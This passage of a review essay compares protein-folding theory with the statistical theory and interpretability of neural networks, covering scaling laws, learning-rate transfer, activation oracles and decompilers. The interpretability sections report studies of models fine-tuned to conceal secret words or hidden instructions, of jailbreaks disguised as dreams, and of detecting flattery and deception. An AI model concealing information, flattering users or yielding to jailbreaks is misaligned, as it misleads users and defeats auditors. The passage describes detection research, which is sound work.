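Martin's own later theory, presented in *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), instead uses the eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix to measure how well the layer is trained. These numbers show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Protein folding comes up in a footnote, where Martin and Hinrichs explain that they chose some notation by analogy with random energy models. Energy landscape theory combines two models and uses the random energy model for misfolded states, but the footnote does not use the funnel.

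### Mapping the minima of small networks

Chemists had tools for studying landscapes without assuming that they were random. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) applied these tools to small networks in *Perspective*. They looked for as many minima as possible and the lowest passes between them, then drew the result as a tree whose branches join at the height of the pass. A single trunk corresponds to one funnel, and several trunks indicate competing structures or glassy behaviour.

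Their networks had to predict which of four stable arrangements a cluster of three atoms would relax into, given its starting distances. The number of minima grew quickly with size:

| Hidden units | Weights | Minima found | Passes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

Low-loss minima misclassified mostly the same test cases as the best minimum, while higher-loss minima differed from it on 20% to 40% of the cases. This agrees with the spin glass picture that many low minima are equally good, but it also shows that small networks have bad minima. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of minima, much as compression does for a cluster of atoms. *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses the same kind of tree to help interpret trained models.

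Researchers cannot list the minima one by one for a network with millions of weights, so they have to sample the landscape instead.

### Sampling the weights of a small transformer

Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026), in *Sampling at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language models*, treated the loss as an energy and sampled networks with probability

P(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T)

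At a low temperature T, nearly all sampled networks have a very low loss. At a higher temperature, the sample includes more networks with a moderate loss, because they outnumber those with a very low loss.

Three networks were trained to fill in hidden residues in artificial protein sequences. The 15,000 sequences, each 86 residues long, were generated using random interaction energies between amino acids, and all had low energy in the native structure of one real protein. The networks trained on 1,000 of them, with about 15% of the residues hidden. Two of the networks were transformers, with one and four blocks. The third was a similar feedforward network that used a simple average over the sequence instead of attention.

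As the temperature rose, the feedforward network's average loss jumped, like the energy of a melting crystal, while the loss of both transformers rose smoothly. All three networks did best on new sequences at intermediate temperatures, just above the point where the loss changed fastest. At low temperatures they fitted the training sequences almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. Because the transformers' loss rose smoothly, their error on both training and new sequences was fairly small over a wide range of temperatures.

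Folding and the feedforward network's jump are both abrupt transitions, but a protein is in its useful state on the cold side of its transition, while the network memorizes on the cold side of its own. This agrees with the warning from Choromanska and colleagues about the lowest minimum and, roughly, with Martin's conjecture about overtraining.

Ghiringhelli and colleagues also asked how much the weights differ between good networks. In the one-block transformer, many layers varied widely. But most of the numbers that scale its internal features were close to zero, so much of the network seemed unused. When they reduced the number of features from 64 to 26 and trained it again, the test error rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, and most layers now had nearly the same weights in every sample. The main exceptions were the two large matrices after the attention step and some constant terms. A similar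 cut also made the weights of the four-block transformer less variable, though not as much.

So the solutions of a network with no spare capacity may be more alike than those of a large network, and in that respect more like a native structure. But the comparison only covers samples from the same simulation, so it could miss equally good solutions far away. Ghiringhelli and colleagues suggest that the wide range of good temperatures explains why large language models work well even though nobody trains them to the lowest possible loss. That is a large extrapolation from such small networks and artificial sequences, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the results scale.

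### One native structure, many solutions

A typical small protein has one native structure, while a large network has an enormous number of equivalent solutions. Some are the same network with its units in a different order. If a layer has 500 hidden units, one can rearrange them in 500! ways, or about 10¹¹³⁴, without changing any output. If the units replace negative values with zero, one can also double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it without changing the output.

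The good solutions also seem to be connected. Huang and Deng describe experiments in which a curved path of low loss joins two separately trained networks, although the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. In experiments by Ainsworth and coworkers, even the straight line had almost no barrier once they reordered one network's units to match the other's. Huang and Deng therefore describe the landscape as a collection of wide, connected valleys. Such a landscape is very different from both a funnel with a single bottom and a glass with isolated traps.

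Entropy works against a protein's native structure but favours good network solutions that lie in wide valleys. A wide valley contains far more weight settings than a narrow one, so random noise in training tends to favour it even when its loss is no lower.

This makes the funnel a weaker precedent for training, because much of funnel theory explains how a chain finds one particular structure among many. But it somewhat strengthens the case for a statistical theory, because if almost all the solutions that training reaches perform alike, their average performance is a good prediction for each one. Two networks that perform alike may still work differently inside.

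### Training is not at equilibrium

The formulas for T_f and T_g assume thermal equilibrium. This is usually reasonable for small proteins, because they fold and unfold many times and always return to the same balance.

Ordinary training has something like a temperature, because each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise. The strength of this noise is roughly proportional to η/S, where η is the step size and S is the batch size, so halving the batch is a bit like doubling the temperature. But Huang and Deng explain that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights. The weights therefore may not settle into the distribution that Ghiringhelli and colleagues sampled, and can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off.

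The place where training stops depends on the route and need not be the lowest point in the landscape, so Levinthal's view of folding fits training better than Anfinsen's does. This weakens the precedent considerably, because an equilibrium theory can predict which solutions exist and how common they are, but not which ones training will reach. A theory of training probably has to describe the route as well as the landscape.

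### What plays the part of evolution?

In energy landscape theory, a protein's funnel comes from natural selection. Structured data could play a similar role for networks. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) argues that the functions people want networks to learn are far simpler than arbitrary ones. They often have symmetries, depend mostly on things that are close together, and break down into simpler parts, so a network can represent them with exponentially fewer weights than an arbitrary function would need.

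This strengthens the precedent, but mainly for how networks handle new examples. In the spin glass model with random answers, gradient descent easily finds a low loss. Structured data are therefore unnecessary for reaching a low loss but necessary for success on new examples, since random answers follow no rule that a network could apply to them. Proteins don't have this division, because random chains mostly fail to fold.

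Engineers may be a better counterpart to evolution. Over decades, they have kept the architectures, starting weights and step sizes that train well and abandoned the others. Today's networks are therefore a selected sample, as natural proteins are. A theory that treats them as typical of all possible networks could go wrong in the same way as one that treats proteins as random chains.

### Reading and changing the weights

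The main advantage interpretation has over structure prediction is that networks are easy to study. Researchers can read and change any weight or activation, and they can save the weights at each step of training. They have no such record of a folding chain. This makes the precedent stronger, because much of the difficulty in protein science was getting the measurements.

Still, access to the weights does not make them easy to understand. Jonathan Martin (no relation to the funnel proposal), Lequerica Mateos and colleagues show in *Machine learning in biological physics* (2024) that the models used for proteins and for language are close mathematical relatives. A Hopfield network with stored patterns ξ_m has, up to constants, an energy of the form

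E = −Σ_m F(x · ξ_m), with F(s) = s²

If F is instead an exponential, the rule for recalling a pattern becomes a weighted average over the stored patterns, which is essentially the attention step in a transformer. But they note that one can usually interpret the weights of a Potts model but not those of a transformer. A Potts coupling always refers to the same positions and amino acids, whereas the effect of a transformer's weight depends on many other weights.

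The sampling experiment gives a small example of the difficulty. Transformers trained only to fill in hidden residues developed attention patterns that resembled the protein's contact map, the list of which residues touch. In the four-block transformer, only one block had such a pattern, and it was not always the same block. The match was also poorer in the trimmed networks, although they filled in residues almost as well. Ghiringhelli and colleagues could recognize the right block because they already had the contact map, but for most networks nobody has a comparable reference.

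The most serious weakness of the comparison is that researchers have no agreed format for describing a network's mechanism. One might describe it as a set of features, another as a circuit of connected units and a third as a short program, and there is no standard way to measure the distance between these descriptions. A protein structure is a list of coordinates, so CASP could score every prediction on one scale. The eigenvalue measure from Martin and Hinrichs has a fixed format and can be computed from the weights alone, but it estimates how well a layer is trained, not what the layer does.

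Behaviour is much closer to a protein structure in this respect, because a network's output on a given input is definite and easy to score. But one can usually find that output by running the network, so a prediction is useful only for inputs that nobody can list or test in advance.

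## What has statistical theory predicted about trained networks?

The spin glass models of the loss rest on assumptions that real networks don't meet. Researchers have since had more success with narrower questions, such as how large a step gradient descent should take, or how far the loss will fall with more training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect these results and argue that a theory is emerging from them, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

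1. For some simplified networks, researchers can solve the equations of training exactly.
2. Networks often become simpler to describe when they are infinitely wide or deep, much as a gas does when it has infinitely many particles.
3. Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, such as the final loss.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings from the rest of the process.
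5. Networks with different designs often behave alike. Several kinds of diffusion model, for example, produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

Learning mechanics would mostly describe "coarse aggregate statistics", quantities averaged or summed over many weights or examples. One of these is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss landscape in any direction. When a network trains on all its examples at once, sharpness typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the step size. A one-dimensional valley with curvature λ shows why, because each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, so the network cannot settle in a valley that sharp. The same limit applies to very different networks and does not show what any of them has learned.

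### Learning rates for wide networks

Engineers usually call the step size η the learning rate. If it is too small, training wastes computing time, and if it is too large, training may never settle. The best value also depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In one test with small image classifiers, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Finding the best value by trial and error on a very large network would be extremely expensive.

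The theory writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ · width^c

and asks which exponent c makes training behave in the same way at every width. Consider a unit that receives input from n others. Its total input is a sum of n terms, each a weight times an activation. The starting weights are random, so the terms largely cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up and their sum grows as n. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient is. One step therefore changes the unit's input by about nη. To keep this change the same at every width, η has to shrink as 1/n, which means that c = −1. A network 32 times as wide needs a learning rate 32 times smaller for these weights.

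Other layers have different exponents. With Adam, c is 0 for the input layer and −1 for the output layer. The output layer's initial weights must also be smaller than usual. With other choices, an infinitely wide network can enter what Huang and Deng call a "lazy" regime, in which its features hardly change during training.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the method. With the right exponents, the best learning rate for an image classifier of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. The researchers then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

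The theory gives the exponents, but researchers still have to find η₀ through experiments on a small network. The method does not cover settings that limit overfitting, and only experiments supported extending it to deeper networks or longer training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

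### Forecasting the loss

A scaling law relates a network's final loss to the resources that went into training it. For computing power C, measured in arithmetic operations, it usually has the form

L(C) = L_∞ + A C^(−α)

L_∞ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because data such as text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit L_∞, A and α to the losses of small networks and use the formula to forecast the loss of a large one.

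An open research project called Marin registered such a forecast in advance for a language model with 25 billion weights. According to the documentation of a smaller model in the series, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the computing power needed to train the large model. *Predict before you train* (2026) also fitted a law to networks trained on particle physics data, and predicted the loss of five larger networks with an average error of 0.26%. Training those larger networks took up to 113 times as much computing power.

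These percentages make the errors look somewhat smaller because they are measured against the total loss, which includes the floor. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, or about 1.3% of the 0.3 that training can still reduce. That would still be very accurate.

The accuracy of a loss forecast depends heavily on the formula used. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a model with 12 billion weights by 0.50. Adding a floor cut the average error on one text prediction test from 22% to 6%. An error in the exponent, α, also has a larger effect the further a forecast extends beyond the data, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If α is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible part of the loss is off by about 6% at 300 times beyond the data and about 15% at a million times.

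Forecasting a model's success on particular tasks is harder. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often models solve a set of problems were reliable only within about a hundredfold range of computing power. Marin's smaller models scored close to chance on such tests even as the probability they gave to correct answers rose smoothly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging a model's losses on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) hides useful information, and that no simple formula fits every task. It proposes replacing the formula with a neural network that learns to forecast task scores from the individual losses. Protein researchers similarly moved from a hand-chosen formula to a learned predictor.

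### Deriving the exponent

A fitted scaling law describes an empirical regularity but doesn't explain why α has the value it does. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on Simon and colleagues, points out that deriving α would be a strong test because α depends on the data, the network's design and the training method together.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for the amount of training text. Their argument starts from how far back in a text a network can learn to look. Correlations between tokens n places apart weaken roughly as n^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, random sampling noise in these correlations is about 1/√P. The network can use a token n places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so the furthest useful distance is

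n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). If the network quickly learns to use everything within reach, putting n* into this expression gives

L − L_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These give a predicted exponent of 0.185, so ten times as much text should cut the reducible loss by about 35%. Doubling the distance that a network can use takes about 3.4 times as much text. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the exponents from training runs, within the margins of error, over most of the range tested.

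The formula has no adjustable parameters, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to train networks on the text to estimate one of its inputs, γ. Another input, β, comes from counting pairs of tokens. They treat γ as a property of the text because different kinds of network gave nearly the same value. The useful distance in their experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, while current language models can take in more than 100,000.

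*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports scaling laws in transformers trained on random walks over networks of points, even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law. Power laws in the data therefore cannot be the only source of scaling laws, though the formula may be right for ordinary text.

### Predicting individual images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) made much more specific predictions. An image diffusion model turns pure noise into a picture, much as AlphaFold 3 turns randomly placed atoms into a structure. A diffusion model that learned to remove noise perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real models produce new images, so something must prevent them from learning to remove noise perfectly.

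Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design imposes two limits. Each pixel's update depends only on a patch of the image around it, and the network treats a patch in the same way wherever it lies. They then calculated the best possible noise removal under these limits. For an image with noise of size σ, the best estimate of a pixel's clean value is

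x̂ = Σ_m W_m c_m, with W_m ∝ exp(−‖p − p_m‖² / 2σ²)

where p is the noisy patch around the pixel, p_m is a patch from any position in any training image, and c_m is the central pixel of that patch. The sum runs over all such patches. As the noise falls, each pixel settles on the training patch that best matches its surroundings, and distant pixels can settle on patches from different images.

Suppose the training set consists of one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. A perfect model could generate only those two images, but the limited model can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

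To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. They used two network designs and four sets of small pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 in their detailed results. Their abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each set. The theory also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

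Kamb and Ganguli had to measure in the trained networks how the patch size changes as the noise falls, and put those values into the formula. For one network trained on faces, a version of the theory that also uses each pixel's position fitted better. The match was weaker for a network with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure memorization. That network often seemed to form a coherent object out of the patchwork that the formula predicted.

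*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to data made of separate symbols. For one common type of model, which fills in hidden symbols, the theory needed assumptions about the network and its training in addition to the two limits.

The formula is also very long, because it contains every patch of every training image. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) acknowledges that the formula matches real models image by image, but calls for a general theory that depends on the training data through only a few parameters. Such a theory would presumably no longer predict individual images.

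### Predicting what a network learns

For some simple tasks, theory can predict which features a network will learn and in what order. The classic example, from Saxe and coworkers in 2014, is a linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The correlations between inputs and correct outputs split into modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. If the task were to list the properties of living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate two kinds of fish.

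For a network with two layers of weights, suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, each mode grows independently. If a mode has strength s in the data and a in the network, then, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A network that starts with a = 0.001 takes 1.04 units of time to get halfway to learning a mode of strength 4, and 3.45 units for a mode of strength 1. Before training starts, anyone with the data can therefore calculate the modes and the order in which the network will learn them. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but the exact equation does not apply to them.

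Another example is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. On a clock with p hours, a network can represent each number a by waves such as cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where k is a whole number. School trigonometry gives the waves for a + b:

cos(2πk(a + b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

Multiplying and adding waves is therefore enough to add the numbers. Simon and colleagues cite several papers that explain mathematically why networks learn such features. They credit some of the inspiration to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the internal features and computations that produce a network's behaviour. Interpretability researchers had found the waves inside trained networks.

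These cases, like the theory of images, go beyond the pattern predictions that Hayek thought were the most one could expect. Researchers could solve them because they could put everything relevant about the data into the calculation. Clock addition follows one short rule, what a linear network learns depends only on a table of correlations, and Kamb and Ganguli used all the training images. In each case, the network or the task was also simple enough to work out the result of training, or the best solution within the network's limits. Neither condition holds for a large language model. Nobody has a short description of what its training text contains, and attention lets it combine distant parts of that text in ways that a theory based on small patches leaves out.

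### The comparison with folding

Each of these results has a rough counterpart in protein science:

| Result for networks | What researchers must supply | Closest result for proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate exponents | The type of layer and the training method | T_f must exceed T_g, whatever the fold |
| Fitted scaling law | Smaller networks of the same family | Correlation of contact order with folding rate |
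| Exponent derived from text | Two statistics of the text | T_f/T_g calculated from the energy gap and roughness |
| Modes of a linear network | All correlations between inputs and outputs | Ground state of a 27-bead chain |
| Individual generated images | All the training images and the patch sizes | The 1989 prediction from 80 stored structures |

The learning-rate exponents are the closest match to the claim that proteins fold because T_f exceeds T_g. They apply to a whole class of networks, and two networks of the same width can share them while performing completely different tasks. The theory of learning rates takes η₀ as given, just as folding theory takes the energy gap δE as given. The derived scaling exponent is similarly general, because many different texts could have the same γ and β.

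Predicting an image or a mode is more like predicting a protein's fold. The theory of images closely resembles the energy function that Friedrichs and Wolynes built from known structures, since both compare a new case with stored examples and give more weight to those that match. But a linear network is far simpler than a language model, just as a 27-bead chain is far simpler than a protein. Statistical theory cannot yet predict what a particular large language model will learn as accurately as AlphaFold predicts the structures of individual proteins.

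### Physics, biology and a critic

Simon and colleagues write that learning mechanics, a quantitative theory of training, will be "too low-level" to settle what a network's features mean without help from other fields. As an example, they ask the reader to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. They leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology.

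They expect interpretability and the theory of training to help each other. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and a theory of training could show when that is true. Interpretability researchers can in turn discover things for theorists to explain, as they did with the waves in clock addition.

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that the most successful networks are recent and unusually easy to measure. They accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but expect theories of separate parts to be useful sooner. Some critics think the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think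 that human experts will stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the paper, finds this last answer the weakest. Its main objection is that learning mechanics will miss what matters most, because "there is no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". The review concludes that the theory could not be used to audit a model. It adds that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that engineers working on language models have not found it useful. It argues that simple models of how networks store features have been more useful, because they led to sparse autoencoders.

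The complaint about usefulness is partly fair. The reviewer accepts learning-rate transfer as an exception, but notes that one can also derive it from a very simple model. The argument above about a sum of n terms needs little more than such a model. Still, Marin used a transfer rule of this family to train the models behind its forecast, so the theory has some practical use for language models.

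Kamb and Ganguli's formula describes quite accurately what certain trained networks compute, so the objection about particular networks is too strong as a general claim. It is correct so far for language models, however. An auditor would learn almost nothing from a language model's scaling law about whether the model had learned to deceive its users, because two models with the same loss could differ in that respect.

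## Can one trained model explain another?

An auditor who wants to know whether a language model has learned to deceive its users needs information about that particular model. AlphaFold supplies this kind of information about proteins, taking in one sequence and giving out one structure. Its counterpart for neural networks would take in a network's weights or activations and give out a description of what the network has learned, or of how it computes its answers. Nobody has built such a model for a whole language model, but several methods do part of the job:

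| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one token | A short list of active features |
| Automated description | Passages where one feature is active | A phrase that describes the feature |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations and a question | A list of active concepts and an answer |
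| Natural language autoencoder | Activations at one token | A few short paragraphs |
| Decompiler | All the weights | A program |

Only the decompiler reads the weights, which correspond to a protein's sequence. The other methods work with activations, which the network produces when it runs on a particular input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that activations cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless someone knows which inputs to try.

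### Dictionaries of features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network stores more features than it has units, each as a direction that involves many units at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It converts the activations x at one token into a much longer list of feature strengths, sets all but the k largest to zero, and rebuilds x from the rest:

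z = TopK(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖² and requires no labeled data. The dictionaries that Liu and colleagues trained on ESMFold recovered 86% to 90% of the variance in its residue activations.

The features have no names at first, and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to name them. A program collects the passages where a feature is most active, and a language model writes a phrase that fits them. A second model, given only the phrase, predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. The phrase's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

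A description can fit the passages and still miss what the feature contributes. In one example, a language model had to work out a user's gender, and the relevant features for a male user had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A reader would have to guess that the names stood for a gender.

### Answering questions about activations

A language model can also learn to take activations as input, much as some models take images. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a broader version of it. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds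 an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions that the model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 600,000 examples, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These need no labels, so any text can supply more.

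The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to conceal information. For example, each of 20 models output hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

| Task | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
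| Report a hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| State facts about invented people (open-weight models) | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |

Despite these gains, simpler methods sometimes do better. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, having the model complete a message that begins "The secret is" worked better than the oracle, without reading any activations. The models that had learned facts about invented people answered over 80% of open questions correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode these facts very robustly, which would limit any method that reads activations. They also report that the oracle often guesses wrongly because it was not trained to express doubt.

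Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved how activation oracles are trained. Their largest single gain came from having a language model split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that were hard to answer from the text of the first. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the full set of changes raised the score from 0.24 to 0.44. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, the oracles did not beat a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

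Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder adds a bottleneck so that a person can see what an answer was based on. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts out of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and the question. The two parts first train together on web text, where the decoder predicts 16 tokens from the concepts for the previous 16. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what a model assumes about its user. On gender and age, which were held out of training, it matched a similar model without a bottleneck.

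They also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder's output mentioned the dangerous action half the time, while the alternatives, including asking the model itself, did so less than 30% of the time. With another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

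### From an activation to an answer

All of these question-answering models depend on training questions whose answers someone knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They trained two copies of a language model together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

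FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation vector. Both copies first practised on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read a passage and listed what a language model would probably be attending to. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

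One of their examples shows the whole process. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had found that a smaller Claude model plans its rhyme before starting the second line.

1. They recorded the activation vector at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line.
2. The verbalizer turned this vector into several snippets of text. They describe a humorous verse for children that will probably end with "rabbit" or "habit". They also mention a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was nowhere in the prompt.
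3. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
4. The reconstructor converted both versions back into vectors, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction Δ.
5. They added a multiple of Δ to the model's activations at the line break and let it continue writing.

With the change, one version of the second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The change worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme and that the explanation captured the plan, even though the same explanation included an invented heading.

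Adding a direction built from text about mice might only make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem by asking the model for a random odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and added the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random directions had less effect. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and it didn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

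The method requires a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 processors, and each explanation is up to about 500 tokens long. An auditor can therefore explain only selected parts of a long conversation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a related method, Oracle Lens, which produces phrases and can also map them back to directions in the activations.

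### Reading the weights

A decompiler needs examples of weights paired with known programs. The compiler *Tracr* (2023) can make them by converting programs into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose functions correspond to parts of a transformer.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to train a decompiler on many pairs of inputs and correct answers, much as DeepMind trained AlphaFold. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one into a network. The decompiler takes in a network's weight matrices and writes out a program piece by piece. On 1,000 new networks, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals.

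Some of the decompiler's output may be memorized from its training set. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5% had an exact duplicate in the sample, so a new test program has a fair chance of matching one of the 533,000 in the training set. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. At that ratio, a language model with ten billion weights would need a decompiler with ten trillion.

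Gradient descent produces dense weights with no obvious order, unlike compiled weights, which are mostly zeros in a clear pattern. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) examines small transformers trained in the ordinary way on simple algorithmic tasks. Its method rewrites the network as a long program, then removes every part that the behaviour does not depend on and replaces learned components with simple operations where it can. The result is often a short, readable program. However, the method relies on a search guided by experiments on each network, so it is closer to determining a protein's structure in the laboratory than to predicting it.

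### Is the explainer reading the network?

An explainer is itself a language model. If it recovers the input text from the other model's activations and then answers using what it learned in its own training, its answer will often be correct but reveal nothing about the other model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. An explainer trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from Llama 3.1's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama given only the input text did equally well. With Ministral, using only the text gave better results (68% against 61%). Correct answers to these questions therefore cannot show that explainers work, although earlier papers had used them as evidence.

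They then trained a model on facts about invented people with invented foods and countries, so that the explainer could not have learned the answers in its own training. The explainer's accuracy was zero for every kind of fact. They also reversed the test, training the explainer on the facts and giving it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. The explainer gave the favourite food it had been taught 45% of the time, although the activations could not have contained that information.

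The 14% that Karvonen and colleagues reached on a similar test suggests that broader training helps only somewhat. Using a different model as the explainer would also make borrowed knowledge easier to spot. Li and colleagues found that this approach mostly failed. Ministral scored at most 20% on any kind of question when it used Llama's activations. The approach worked better by 2026. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one explainer for several models and reports that it improves with more training questions, up to 951,000. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that an explainer with four billion weights could outperform explainers built from the larger models themselves.

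Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, devised a stricter test. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and found 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that did not indicate whether the problem was complete. The oracle therefore received activations for identical words from both kinds of problem. It gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

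In another test, researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. This is a weak but nonzero result. The oracle also detected a slight push in a model's activations toward talking like a pirate before any change was visible in the model's writing.

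Bauer and colleagues think part of the poor record comes from how people measure performance. On one task, detecting whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle answered "No" nearly every time and scored 50%. But its probability of "Yes" was higher for the cases with flattery, and ranking by that probability scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. This can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues also used a ranking score on a flattery test and got only 0.60.

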